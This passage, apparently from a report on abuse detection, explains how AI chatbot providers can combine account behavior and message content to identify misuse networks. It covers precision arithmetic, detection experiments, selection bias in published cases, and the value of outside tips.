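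Many sequences of requests are less clear. OpenAI banned a small set of accounts whose users drafted emails inviting US officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, asked where federal employees worked, and sought help installing face-swapping software. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the requests resembled ordinary recruiting or software installation. The users' false corporate identity and interest in politics led it to suspect that they were trying to recruit sources for a foreign intelligence service. But it couldn't determine whether anyone had sent the emails, and it described the intention only as possible. Such evidence more easily justifies a closer look at the accounts than a report to the police.

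### Why behavior and content work better together

Behavior and content work well together as signs of misuse when they have different innocent explanations. A harmless user's reasons for sharing a payment card across accounts usually have nothing to do with their reasons for asking about persuasive letters, so few harmless users should do both by chance.

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and a fraud network runs 100 of them. Two signs each appear in 90% of the network's accounts and 1% of the harmless ones. The signs are independent among the network's accounts.

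| What the provider requires | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious behavior | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Suspicious content | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Both, with unrelated innocent causes | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Both, with overlapping innocent causes | 81 | 100 | 45% |

In the last row, one in ten harmless accounts with one sign also has the other. This might happen at a marketing agency whose staff share a payment card and write sales letters all day. Requiring both signs also means that the provider misses 19 fraudulent accounts instead of 10.

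No study here has measured this gain by comparing confirmed misusers with ordinary users in real chatbot logs. Khilar's experiment, which added artificial misuse to real messages, comes closest. Of the accounts that the group detector flagged, 94–100% belonged to the artificial network, but it found only 12–31% of that network. Khilar then assumed that the provider already knew 30% of the network's accounts, as it might from payment records, and searched for others with similar prompts. This recovered 96–100% of the network. For a network of 50 accounts, that would mean starting with 15 known accounts and ending with at least 48.

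The result is encouraging but probably too optimistic. The search used the true size of the network, which a real investigator wouldn't know, and a threshold based on the test data. In the main experiments, the artificial accounts made up 14–50% of all accounts in a week, far more than one network's share of a large service. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of the links, because the search method changed at the same time.

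*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), a study of social media, found a much smaller gain from adding content to behavioral measures when distinguishing automated accounts from people. The behavioral measures included posting rates relative to an account's age, the balance between followers and accounts followed, and the form of the username. With these measures, a randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen person 97.7% of the time. The figure was 83.0% with content alone and 98.1% with both. Content added little because the study only asked whether a program ran the account. A chatbot provider can often tell that easily, but it must also work out what the program is doing.

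By contrast, Mishra and colleagues found that a model that read the full text did far better than their weighted sum of three signs. Together, these results suggest using behavior to find related accounts and content to judge their purpose. Links between accounts are especially useful when each message is harmless on its own, as in the search-engine spam, and add much less when one person openly asks for help with a crime.

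### What caught cases can't reveal about the rest

Published cases are a selected sample of misuse. A provider must notice the activity, understand it well enough to act, and consider it worth publishing. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because the records contained enough detail to classify the techniques, so the accounts aren't representative even of the hackers Anthropic banned.

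This selection can make a sign look far more common than it is. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful networks, and 300 of them share payment details. If the provider catches 80% of those 300 but only 10% of the other 700, it will catch 240 networks with shared details and 70 without. Shared details would appear in 77% of the known cases but only 30% of all cases. A team that studied only the known cases might make its detector rely more on payment details, and the next set of cases would seem to confirm that choice.

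Trends are uncertain for the same reason. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts rated at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have used Claude for more dangerous work, but the researchers say better detection may also have contributed.

Outside tips can reveal misuse that a provider's own systems might miss. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. Most of the material looked like the work of a local journalist. OpenAI began investigating a similar operation, aimed at several African countries, after a lead from Meta. These cases suggest that serious misuse can look much like an ordinary writing job, but two examples aren't enough to tell how often it does.

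A provider could use such tips to estimate how much its detectors miss. If outsiders reported 40 networks and the detectors had already flagged 10 of them, the detectors would be missing roughly 75% of networks of that kind. The estimate would apply mainly to operations with public results, such as fake news sites, because outsiders rarely see what someone asks a chatbot.

Reviewing a random sample of accounts would cover private misuse too, but the sample would need to be large. If 1 account in 1,000 were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about 10 harmful accounts, and the provider would have to examine the private conversations of about 9,990 harmless people to find them. Even then, reviewers would miss harmful accounts whose conversations looked entirely innocent.
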